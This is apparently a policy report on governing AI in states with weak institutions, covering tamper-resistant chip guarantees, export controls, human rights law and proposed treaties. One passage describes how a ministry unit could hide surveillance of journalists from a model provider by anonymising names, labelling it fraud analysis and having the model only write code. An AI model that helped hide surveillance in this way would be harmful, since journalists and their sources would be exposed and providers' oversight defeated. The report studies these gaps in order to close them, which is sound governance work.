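*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious proposal, in which each AI chip would have a separate "guarantee processor" beside it, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The parties would first agree on a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The guarantee processor would check the chip's work against the rule and then either prove to others that the chip had complied or block the work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would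 disable itself. It could also require an operating licence, so that the chip would stop working unless someone renewed the licence.

This is still a design. Some possible components exist, including open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, but Aarne and Petrie expect many commercial security features to be too weak for use between governments that distrust each other. Companies rush chips to market, and buyers can't easily judge how secure the chips are.

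Tampering is a particular problem when the party that might cheat owns the building where the chips are kept. Aarne and Petrie say that altering a few devices could be enough to break rules on how people use or fine-tune a model, while evading rules on training would take many more. They suggest closely testing one finished device in every thousand, which would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised in the factory. For the sixteen chips needed to run Kimi K3, the chance would be only 1.6 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁶). Factory tests would also not detect changes that the ministry made later.

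Buyers may also fear that the maker has hidden a way to spy on them or switch off their chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could then trust the device if it believed the blocs would not conspire. Treaties could use such hardware too, but a limited-capacity state would probably have little say in the design.

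Even perfect hardware can enforce only rules that a machine can check. It could not enforce a ban on persecuting journalists, but it might be able to ensure that a ministry runs only an approved, unaltered model, which would stop the ministry from removing the model's safeguards. Those safeguards would still have to recognise the abuse, and Claude's often failed to do so in China and Iran. Aarne and Petrie also accept that small amounts of computing power would probably remain outside the system.

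### An interior ministry that tracks journalists

Suppose an interior ministry buys an AI service to answer letters, sort permit applications and look for benefit fraud. Six months later, a special unit starts using it to combine journalists' articles, phone records and border crossings to work out who their sources might be. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how each control works.

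| Form of supply | Who could notice | Who could act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, from the requests | The provider | Seconds to refuse a request; days to months to find the pattern and close the account |
| Hosted model inside a contractor's software | The contractor, and perhaps the provider | Either company | Similar, but often slower |
| Rented chips | The operator, usually only after a leak | The operator or its government | Hours to days once it knows |
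| Exported chips | Insiders, victims or reporters; inspectors only with luck | The exporting government | Weeks to stop new supplies; existing chips keep running |
| Downloaded weights on hardware the ministry already has | Insiders, victims or reporters | Local courts or parliament | Possibly never |

A careless unit using a hosted model may reveal its purpose in its first request by writing "find this journalist's sources". A more careful unit would replace names with numbers and describe the work as fraud analysis. It might also ask the model only to write the software, and then run that software on phone records that never leave the ministry. The provider would then have to recognise the software's purpose from its design, as Anthropic apparently did in Mali.

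If the ministry uses a contractor's software, the provider may be able to identify only the contractor's account. Closing that account could also cut off the contractor's other customers, such as clinics. The contractor could cut off only the special unit, but may depend on the ministry for most of its income.

The operator of rented chips would probably see no change, because the unit would use the same sixteen chips for the same hours. If a newspaper exposed the project, the operator could end the rental the same day. The ministry would then lose its computing power but keep its files and its copy of the model.

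If the ministry owns the chips, the exporting government can revoke a licence or blacklist the ministry, though there may be no licence to revoke, since many countries don't need one. A location check would find the chips at the right address and a usage report would show the right model, so neither would reveal the project. An outsider could stop the project only if the hardware needed regular permission to run, and withholding that permission would also stop the permit office's work.

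In every version, a journalist may be the first to suspect misuse, perhaps when a police officer mentions a private meeting. OpenAI lets outsiders report misuse, but the journalist would have to guess which company's model the ministry uses. A public register of government AI contracts would make reporting much easier, if the ministry entered its contracts honestly.

### Should companies police governments?

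Many officials dislike the idea of a private company telling a state how to govern. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors of US law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for surveillance. One senior official said this amounted to a moral judgement on how those agencies do their jobs. Albergotti adds that an agency with Microsoft Office doesn't have to ask what it may use Excel for. WDBO also quotes a complaint about "value judgments at societal scale" made without democratic oversight.

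Closing a ministry's account isn't policing in one sense, because the company can't search the ministry or arrest anyone. Any supplier may also refuse to take part in repression. But closing the account becomes harder to justify as the government depends more on the service. If the ministry also pays pensions through the account, a foreign company's decision can leave thousands of people without money.

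Companies also judge customers of unequal power, and a powerful one can retaliate. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Few limited-capacity states could do comparable damage to an American AI company, so it can be stricter with them. That may protect their citizens, but their governments have reason to call it unfair.

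International standards would help, because companies would then be applying rules that governments had accepted. SIPRI finds that states still have no specific code on which military and security uses of AI are too risky. Until they agree on one, somebody has to decide case by case. The objection is persuasive where a court or parliament can stop the ministry, but much less so in the example above, where nobody else can see the requests and the journalists have no judge to turn to.

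Better contracts could reduce the harm from a wrong or clumsy decision. Each department could have a separate account, so that the provider could cut off the special unit without stopping pensions. Contracts could also require the provider to show its evidence to an agreed outside body, such as a regional court, before closing an account permanently. The provider would still need to be able to suspend access immediately, because advance warning would give the unit time to move its work to a local model.

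## Which existing international rules already apply?

No international rule yet requires every state to control advanced AI. The closest rule is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which binds every state but covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Human rights law forbids much of the surveillance that Ugandan and Malian agencies have carried out, but no outside body can force a government to obey it. Most of the other arrangements are voluntary or still under negotiation.

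| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who checks | Help for weaker states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Every state | Keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state groups | A Security Council committee, mostly from governments' own reports | On request, from volunteers |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Nobody in law; 42 states take part | License exports of listed arms and dual-use goods | Nobody | Briefings, and lists that anyone can copy |
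| Pall Mall Process | Nobody in law; more than 20 states support its code | Restrain the sale and use of commercial hacking tools | Nobody | Promises of training |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Keep public uses of AI consistent with human rights | A conference of the parties | Encouraged, not guaranteed |
| UN arms embargoes | Every state | Supply no arms to certain countries or groups | Panels of experts | Very little |
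| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | More than 170 parties | Respect privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly | A committee of independent experts | Advice from the UN human rights office |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Nobody | None | Nobody | Shared evidence and a seat in the discussion |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | None yet | Nobody yet | Some travel funding for delegates |

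### A duty on every state

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members without their consent. Some governments complained at the time that fifteen countries were making law for the whole world. The Council had in mind A. Q. Khan, who had confessed two months before the vote to selling Pakistani nuclear technology abroad.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) bars states from supporting any non-state group that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons, and against helping or financing anyone who tries. They must also guard the relevant materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit and re-exports.

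The criminal laws that international rules require apply to AI even though they don't mention it. Suppose a member of an armed group in Somalia uses a downloaded model to plan the production of a toxin weapon. Somalia has to make that attempt a crime, whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a book. Someone who knowingly fine-tuned the model for the group would be an accomplice.

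It is less clear whether a state must control the model itself. The duty to control exports covers "related materials", meaning materials, equipment and technology that could help someone make or use the weapons and that come under a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list. A model trained specifically to design nerve agents might qualify, because existing lists already cover some technology for making them. The ability to answer chemistry questions is not enough to make a general-purpose chatbot qualify.

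The reference to national lists could widen the duty. If China finalises its draft controls on the weights of leading models, it could argue that being on a national list makes those weights related materials. The United States gave up its best basis for such an argument in November 2026, when it removed its control on model weights. But the safer reading is that each state's list defines only that state's obligations, since it would be strange if one country could create duties for 192 others by changing its own list.

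The resolution doesn't cover an interior ministry that tracks journalists, because surveillance has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction and because the definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. An official who sells weapons technology without that authority, as Khan claimed to have done, can still count as a non-state actor.

Resolution 1540 also does not cover most hacking, such as criminals using AI to encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom. It does apply if hackers break into a laboratory to steal instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen as a weapon.

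### What happens when a state lacks the means

A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the resolution. It collects national reports, records each state's laws and measures in a table called a matrix, and passes on requests for help. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

Some states have still not submitted even their first reports under Security Council Resolution 1540, which were due in October 2004. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 states had reported by November 2025 and eight had not. Eight were also missing a year earlier, when the Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* (2024) listed them as Somalia, North Korea, The Gambia, Eswatini, Mauritania, Chad, Mali and Guinea. North Korea is probably unwilling to report. In Somalia, where the government controls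 little beyond the capital, a shortage of officials who could write the report is at least as plausible an explanation as unwillingness.

A state's latest report may be years old. Liberia last submitted one in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Haiti named its first contact person for Resolution 1540 only in 2026.

Implementation rates differ widely by region. *Towards the Next Decade* (2024), an article by Bosman, a researcher at the South African Institute of International Affairs, reports that the 2021 rate was 38 percent for African states and 86 percent for Western European and similar states. Africa's rate had been 30 percent in the previous review, five years earlier. At that pace, it would take about thirty years to reach the Western level. Bosman adds that Africa's progress on border and export controls, which matter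 most for smuggled hardware, was only 4 percent.

These rates largely reflect what governments have put on paper. Albright and colleagues found that states score much worse on enforcing trade controls than on legislating for them, so the gap in practice is probably wider.

Few states ask for the help that is available. Forty-six countries and 20 organisations had offered assistance by November 2025, and the 1540 Committee received five new requests that year. Benin and Guatemala made two of them, according to the Committee's *What's New?* page. One likely reason is that a good request takes some capacity to write. A customs service that has never looked for weapons-related goods may not know which scanner, law or training course it needs.

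The help can also be very small compared with the task. In February 2026, India trained just over 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, in a four-day course on trade controls, or about two or three people per country. Costa Rica got more attention. In April, a workshop funded by Germany brought together more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to draft a national plan. But Costa Rica is easier to help than Chad because it is a stable democracy with a working civil service.

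The Committee has its own shortages. A British diplomat told UNODA that members failed to agree on a work programme in 2025 after six drafts. They agreed quickly in 2026 because the new draft avoided subjects likely to cause disputes. The Council was slow to appoint a chair, the Committee's group of experts had vacancies, and UN staff cuts had slowed translation.

Committee members and officials have discussed AI repeatedly without making a new rule about it. The UAE Mission to the UN warned the Council that non-state groups could misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. According to the United Nations, South Korea used an August 2025 debate to ask the Committee to consider whether its matrix was still adequate, because the template dated from 2017. The next comprehensive review, in 2027, would be the obvious occasion to update it, but that may be difficult for a group that reached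 agreement by leaving out disputed subjects.

The UN office supporting the Committee has proposed an AI tool to help weak customs services identify controlled goods and spot suspicious exports. In mid-2026, the office was still looking for partners and funding. The tool could ease the shortage of specialists, but someone would still have to inspect the goods physically.

Uganda shows the limits of this kind of cooperation. In March 2026 it hosted a regional course on stopping illegal transfers of chemicals, with its tax authority as a partner. But a government can cooperate against chemical weapons while its police use cameras against protesters, and Resolution 1540 gives other states no authority over how the cameras are used.

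### The suppliers' list

Most countries' controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods start from the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states founded in 1996. India became its 42nd member in December 2017. The others include the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe. South Africa is the only African member, and Argentina and Mexico are the only Latin American members. China and Israel are not members, though Israel copies the lists into its own law.

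Members agree on the lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to approve an export. They exchange some information about sales and refusals, but nobody inspects the members. A state that wants to join has to show that it has effective export controls, which excludes states with the weakest controls. Those states can copy the published lists, but the lists are of little use if customs officers can't recognise the items on them.

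Consensus has become harder to reach. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2023) describes how Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted coordinated work on export controls. Members have since adopted new controls at home without consensus. In September 2025, for example, the European Commission added quantum computers and some chip-making equipment to the EU's list after the usual process failed to produce agreement. Acting separately is quicker, but an exporter in one member country may then need a licence that a competitor in another doesn't.

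### What went wrong with intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's attempt to control spyware is the best precedent for listing risky software. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and researchers found that repressive governments were using European surveillance products. In December 2013, Wassenaar members adopted a British proposal to control products connected with "intrusion software", which they defined as software that evades a device's defences to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

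The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement deliberately left intrusion software itself off their export control list. If it were listed, a victim who carried an infected phone across a border might technically be exporting a controlled item. The states instead listed the systems that create, deliver or operate the software, such as the console a police officer uses to select a target, and the technical knowledge needed to develop the software.

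The part about technology caused trouble because security researchers find flaws by writing code that exploits them, then send that code to the company that has to fix the flaw. A researcher in Texas who emailed such code to a software company in Brazil could have needed an export licence. So could a multinational company whose American engineers discussed an attack with colleagues in India. Attackers could have continued their work while the researchers and engineers waited for permission.

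BIS proposed a strict American version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard dropped out of a hacking contest in Japan because it could not be sure of complying with the rules there. BIS abandoned the draft, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed their export controls on intrusion software. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and they excluded ordinary software updates. They also narrowed the control on systems that operate intrusion software to cover only command and control. The United States put its version into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed to the controls. Open-weight models now match the cyber abilities of closed ones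 within months, so a similar process for AI could finish long after the models it was meant to control are obsolete.

The listing did not stop sales to abusive governments, because it only required sellers to apply for a licence, and officials who could have refused often granted one. Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a broad licence in 2015 and revoked it the next year, after leaked files had shown customers in Sudan and Ethiopia. Israel required licences for NSO Group's Pegasus and granted them for many countries.

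The entry's wording might cover an AI model that a surveillance company had trained specially to produce intrusion software. It would probably not cover Kimi K3, which has many other uses and is free to download.

### How today's lists treat AI

SIPRI's 2026 analysis, by the export-control researcher Kolja Brockmann, explains how officials can classify the parts of an AI system under the present lists, mainly as software or technology. Software is controlled if a list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology is specific information, such as plans, formulae or technical models, and is controlled only if it is "required" to give a listed item its controlled performance.

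Both tests depend on a link to a particular listed item. Brockmann suggests looking for that link at each stage of building a model. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely pass either test, even if the finished model did. The purpose of training data is usually clearer, because someone has selected and labelled it for a task. The finished model is more specific still, because its developers have trained it to perform that task well.

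The table applies this reasoning to some typical cases. National authorities could disagree about several of them, because they interpret "specially designed" differently.

| Item | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithm | No licence | Too many uses, and usually public |
| Aerial photographs labelled to train a missile's targeting system | Perhaps controlled as technology | Someone prepared them for a listed weapon |
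| The model that steers the missile | Probably controlled as software | Its developer designed it for a listed weapon |
| General-purpose closed model | Usually no licence under the lists | No specific link to a listed item |
| Face-recognition system for city police | Usually no licence under the lists | No specific entry for it |
| Open-weight model | Usually exempt | Already in the public domain |

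The method works best for weapons because arms companies often collect and label their own data, which leaves good evidence of what the model is for. It works much less well for general-purpose products sold off the shelf, which are what an interior ministry is most likely to buy. Brockmann accepts that controls could not cover every transfer of such models and data without seriously disrupting AI development and ordinary trade.

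Catch-all clauses can require a licence for unlisted software that is going to a programme for weapons of mass destruction, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. A French company might therefore need a licence to send image-recognition software to an armed force in Libya. These clauses would not apply to the same software sent to Uganda's police, because Uganda is not under a UN arms embargo and policing is not a military use.

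Brockmann proposes that states publish their interpretations of the two tests, add entries for sensitive products such as face recognition, and extend the military clause to other high-risk users and destinations. The last change would do the most to limit misuse by governments with limited capacity, because officials could act on what the buyer is likely to do, even when the software is ordinary. But officials would also have to judge foreign police forces openly, which is diplomatically awkward. A new Wassenaar entry would need Russia's agreement, but the EU could add an entry to its own list without that agreement.

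### Rules against spying on citizens

Human rights law applies directly to the government that does the spying. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, whether a detective or an AI system carries it out. Uganda and Mali are parties to the treaty, while China has signed but not ratified it.

Mali's surveillance platform, Lakana 360, looks very hard to defend under this treaty, because it writes dossiers without checking for the court orders that Malian law requires. Mali also accepts individual complaints, so someone tracked by the intelligence service could take a case to the UN's Human Rights Committee. They would first have to find out about the tracking, and then they would normally have to try the Malian courts. A decision can take years, and the Committee cannot enforce it.

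Governments can also withdraw from oversight by the stronger courts. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can issue binding judgments, but individuals can sue only states that have agreed to let them. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire all agreed and later withdrew their consent. Rwanda and Tanzania did so even though both have top scores in ITU's cybersecurity index.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written the first binding treaty devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the AI activities of public authorities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people ways to complain. The treaty sets looser duties for companies that don't work for the state.

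The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not entered into force by the end of 2025. Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine were among its signatories. Eleven countries outside the Council helped negotiate it, including Peru and Costa Rica, but none were African. Other countries can join by invitation once it is in force.

The convention's main weakness is that parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. They must still respect their other human rights obligations, but the convention adds little to those when the intelligence service is involved. Even if Mali had joined, its government could have claimed this exception for Lakana 360.

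The Pall Mall Process deals with the companies that sell hacking tools and the governments that buy them. Britain and France started it in London in February 2024, and a voluntary code followed in Paris in April 2025. Governments that endorse the code promise to control exports of these tools, regulate their own use, buy only from responsible vendors and support victims. More than twenty states have endorsed it, including Ghana, Moldova and Kosovo. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, was not among the first supporters.

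A government that wants to behave well but has no law on spyware can still use the code as a list of what such a law should contain. But a government that bought spyware to use against its opponents can decline to sign it. US controls on abusive spyware vendors have more force because they apply whether or not a vendor's customers have endorsed the code.

### Rules for war

UN arms embargoes bind every supplier, and several apply to states with weak institutions. SIPRI found that in 2022 the embargoes on the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan's Darfur region were partial. They banned supplies to armed groups but let governments receive arms if suppliers obtained permission or gave notice.

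The governments concerned resented these conditions, and disagreement in the Council grew. By the end of 2024, the Council had lifted the restrictions on supplies to the Congolese, Somali and Central African governments while keeping those on armed groups. AI controls for weak states could meet similar opposition, because a government fighting an insurgency will argue that outside restrictions weaken the only authority that could impose order, and over time it may win the argument.

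Haiti is under a broader arms embargo covering the whole territory, with exceptions such as supplies for UN-authorised missions. The UN Security Council's *Assessment of progress achieved on the key benchmarks* (2026) is part of the regular reviews of these sanctions, which also include travel bans and frozen assets. The gangs that control much of Port-au-Prince still buy guns from abroad.

An embargo on arms and related equipment clearly covers an attack drone with target-recognition software, such as the Kargu-2 in Libya, but it may not cover a chatbot subscription that an army uses to translate intercepted messages. The UN's panels of experts would be unlikely to notice the subscription, because they find violations by examining wreckage, shipping papers and flight records. They can only report the violations they do find.

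The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 also requires its parties to assess, before exporting conventional weapons, whether the weapons could contribute to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and to refuse the export if the risk is overriding. Many African states are parties, but the United States and Russia are not. The treaty covers tanks, aircraft, missiles and similar weapons along with their parts, so it applies to AI mainly when the AI is built into one of them.

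No treaty specifically covers weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The United Nations has noted that there is no agreed definition of artificial intelligence. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments promised to move the talks forward urgently, according to UNODA's yearbook. But the talks work by consensus, so one military power can hold them up.

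The group of experts had instructions to prepare the elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Nothing from that conference could bind a government before May 2027, because a new protocol binds only the states that accept it and takes effect six months after twenty have done so.

Some limited-capacity states want a stronger rule than the big military powers do. In April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted a conference at which West African governments called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They would gain much from one because they are more likely to be attacked with such weapons than to build them. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Libya and Sudan, where foreign drones have already been used in fighting, are not parties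 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so a protocol to it on autonomous weapons would not bind them unless they joined.

### Cybercrime and the UN's new AI bodies

The closest existing rule for states that cannot police their territory is a voluntary UN norm from 2015, under which governments should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber activity. The word "knowingly" exempts a government that does not know what is happening in its data centres. That is fair to a weak state, but it also lets a dishonest one claim it did not know.

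The UN Convention against Cybercrime, a binding treaty, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It requires parties to outlaw hacking and online fraud, share electronic evidence and consider requests for technical help. This could make it easier to prosecute people who run AI-assisted scams from Cambodia. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use the treaty to get evidence against journalists and exiles, because its rules on sharing evidence also cover many serious crimes committed without hacking.

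The newest UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, produce evidence and discussion. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) traces both to a General Assembly resolution. The panel has 40 seats for experts serving in a personal capacity, and it publishes summaries of the evidence without telling governments what to do. All UN members can join the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

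Neither body deals with military AI. The panel could still be valuable to a small foreign ministry with no AI specialists, because its assessment of the risks doesn't come from a company or a rival power. A separate Assembly resolution encourages countries to help each other build AI capacity, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also note a report by the UN Secretary-General on ways to pay for it. The funding would be voluntary, as it is for Resolution 1540, where many offers of help have not yet given the weakest states working controls.

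## What new international agreements have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several agreements that would go further than existing rules by making a country's access to AI depend on outside checks. No government has adopted any of them. Their main purpose is to stop anyone from building a dangerously capable new model, so they would do little to stop an interior ministry from using an ordinary model to track journalists.

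| | Chips for safeguards | Country certification | Great-power non-proliferation | Halt treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a state gets in | Passes frontier AI rules that an international agency accepts | An international body certifies its regulation | No membership; suppliers judge buyers | Signs, then declares every sizeable group of chips |
| Who inspects | The agency, at first remotely and through documents | The certifying body | Exporting governments and their intelligence services | International inspectors, and the US and China separately |
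| Penalty | No large purchases of the best chips | Members refuse its AI goods | No chips; sabotage of the most threatening projects | No chips, then sanctions, then possibly disruption |
| A willing state that cannot comply | Waits, perhaps with help, until it passes | Its companies lose customers, even if they are careful | Gets few chips and has no right of appeal | Moves its chips to a monitored site or switches them off |

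### Chips in return for safeguards

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return, they can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Members may not export nuclear material to these states unless the material is under IAEA safeguards.

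Belfield (2024) adapts this bargain to chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set standards for training frontier models, check that countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

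To qualify, a government would need rules for companies that train the largest models, currently those using about 10²⁶ calculations. The rules might require companies to assess risks before training, protect the model's weights from theft and let independent testers examine the model before release. Malawi would therefore need a regulator even though no Malawian company is likely to train such a model for many years. Belfield argues that without such rules, a foreign developer could use the country as a "compute haven", much as companies use tax havens.

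The agency would start with light inspections. It would compare companies' published policies with their commitments, then try remote checks on chips, and only later send auditors to data centres. The IAEA, founded in 1957, didn't settle its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

Belfield also proposes tracking the chips themselves. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a registry of who owns them. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. This could work even in a country with weak customs enforcement, because a dealer in Dubai would have to worry about what a buyer in Juba did with the chips.

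A state that failed would lose access to new chips but could apply again after improving. Belfield expects the penalty to hurt because the best chips become outdated within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive. The penalty would matter much less to a state that already has sixteen chips and is satisfied with Kimi K3 than to one that wants to train frontier models.

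Belfield includes training and help with computing infrastructure in the agency's mission for willing states that couldn't pass, but he doesn't say how much help they could count on. He also suggests that suppliers could sell such states chips with deliberately slow connections between them. Buyers could still run many finished models on these chips, whether for a health ministry or a secret police force, but would struggle to combine them for a large training run.

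Limited-capacity states would have little influence on the standards, at least at first. Belfield expects the standards to grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, and the eleven members he lists are ten rich countries and the European Union. Kenya, the only African member, had joined by the time the network first met in November 2024. Belfield accepts that outsiders may call the arrangement unfair, as many have called the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons.

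### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual companies or AI projects. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

The proposal borrows from the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses how well countries fight money laundering. FATF is the best guide to what might happen to a willing state that can't comply. It puts countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Uganda (listed from 2020 to 2024) and Mali (2021 to 2025) both improved enough to leave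 the list, so this kind of pressure can work on states with weak institutions. But leaving the list is only evidence that a state supervises its financial system better, and doesn't show that it has more control over its police or intelligence service.

Certification is practical because a small international staff can review one regulator per country more easily than thousands of companies. But companies suffer for their government's failures. A Kenyan software company that tested its products carefully could still lose its European customers if Kenya's regulator failed the review. The company would then have good reason to press for a better regulator, and certification may be intended to create that pressure.

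The threat is weak against a country that exports little involving AI. South Sudan sells mostly oil, so a ban on its AI products would have little effect. The import rule would also be hard to enforce. A French customs officer inspecting shirts can't see whether the designer used an AI system from an uncertified country, and would have to rely on the exporter's paperwork.

As its title says, the proposal covers only civilian AI. An army would therefore fall outside it, and an intelligence service probably would too.

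### Non-proliferation led by the great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a plan for the strongest states but does not propose a treaty that other states could join. The plan relies partly on deterrence. If one power tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking or, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres.

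The proposal also covers non-proliferation: the great powers would keep AI that could help make biological weapons or attack infrastructure away from terrorists and rogue states. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards on models. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals could cooperate on this because terrorists threaten all of them, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

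In this plan, limited-capacity states matter mostly as places where chips could go missing. Such a state would have to let exporting governments check on deliveries, and it could lose its supply if it refused or if chips disappeared. The plan could start quickly because it doesn't need the consent of a hundred governments. But those governments would have no vote, no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to, so a state willing to comply might not learn what it had to improve.

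### A treaty to halt the most dangerous development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call on governments to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that superintelligence built with today's methods could lead to human extinction. Their proposal is the easiest to examine in detail because they have written a full draft treaty.

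The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council, where each would have a veto, but they could admit other members.

Any state that joined would have to:

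- find and declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s within 120 days, and update the list every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval;
- accept continuous monitoring of the declared chips;
- open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council ordered a special inspection, up to 20 times a year;
- create or empower an agency to punish banned AI research.

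The first duty, to declare chips, would cover some quite small users, because the draft counts the chips' memory as well as their speed and sets the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's files take up 1,560 gigabytes, so a security agency that held the whole model in its chips' memory would have to declare those chips. But inspectors would be looking for forbidden training, so the agency could declare its two servers, pass every inspection and keep using the model to compile dossiers.

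Parts of the draft would be easier for a weak state to carry out than they look. The council's members would fund the regular budget, and international staff would help to find the chips. Owners of small clusters might be able to move them to a larger monitored data centre and keep using them remotely. Under the strictest rule, chips must stay switched off if inspectors can't verify how they are used. If fighting made a hospital's data centre too dangerous to visit, the hospital could lose the use of its chips even though it had broken no rule.

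Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states that stayed out of the treaty, and would need the treaty body's permission to sell them many ordinary processors, including the kinds in most smartphones. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this later. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

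Scher and colleagues concede that rulers could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral controls could limit such abuse. This argument is less convincing for a country without independent courts, where an agency with a treaty duty to track AI researchers could easily also track dissidents who are programmers.

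They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### Would a state want to join?

Most of these designs depend on access being worth more than the trouble of qualifying for it. A government gains from joining if:

value of access − cost of compliance > value of what it can get outside

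The table applies this to an imaginary country. All the numbers are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Access | Cost of compliance | Aid for members | Net value of joining | Value outside | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| Open models improve | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 75 | No |
| Open models improve, with aid | 100 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 75 | Yes |
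| A rival sells chips without conditions | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 95 | No |
| A rival sells chips, with aid | 100 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 95 | No |

At the start, the country gains 30 by joining. Better open models reduce this gain, because non-members can use them too and members already have something at least as good. Aid of 20 is then enough to make joining worthwhile again. If there is a rival supplier, aid of 20 is too little, because members would have to pay more than 25.

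In the table, any country that pays for compliance passes, but a weak state can't count on that. If it has only an even chance of passing, its expected access at the starting point is worth 70 (half of 100 plus half of 40). After spending 30 on inspectors and new laws, it has 40 left, the same as if it had not joined, so it has no reason to try. Training that raised its chances to 90 percent would raise the net value of joining to 64, so technical help can matter as much as money.

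The calculation also treats the country as having a single interest. A president who relies on surveillance to stay in power may see inspection as a grave threat, even if farmers and hospitals would gain from membership, and more money for the health ministry wouldn't change that view.

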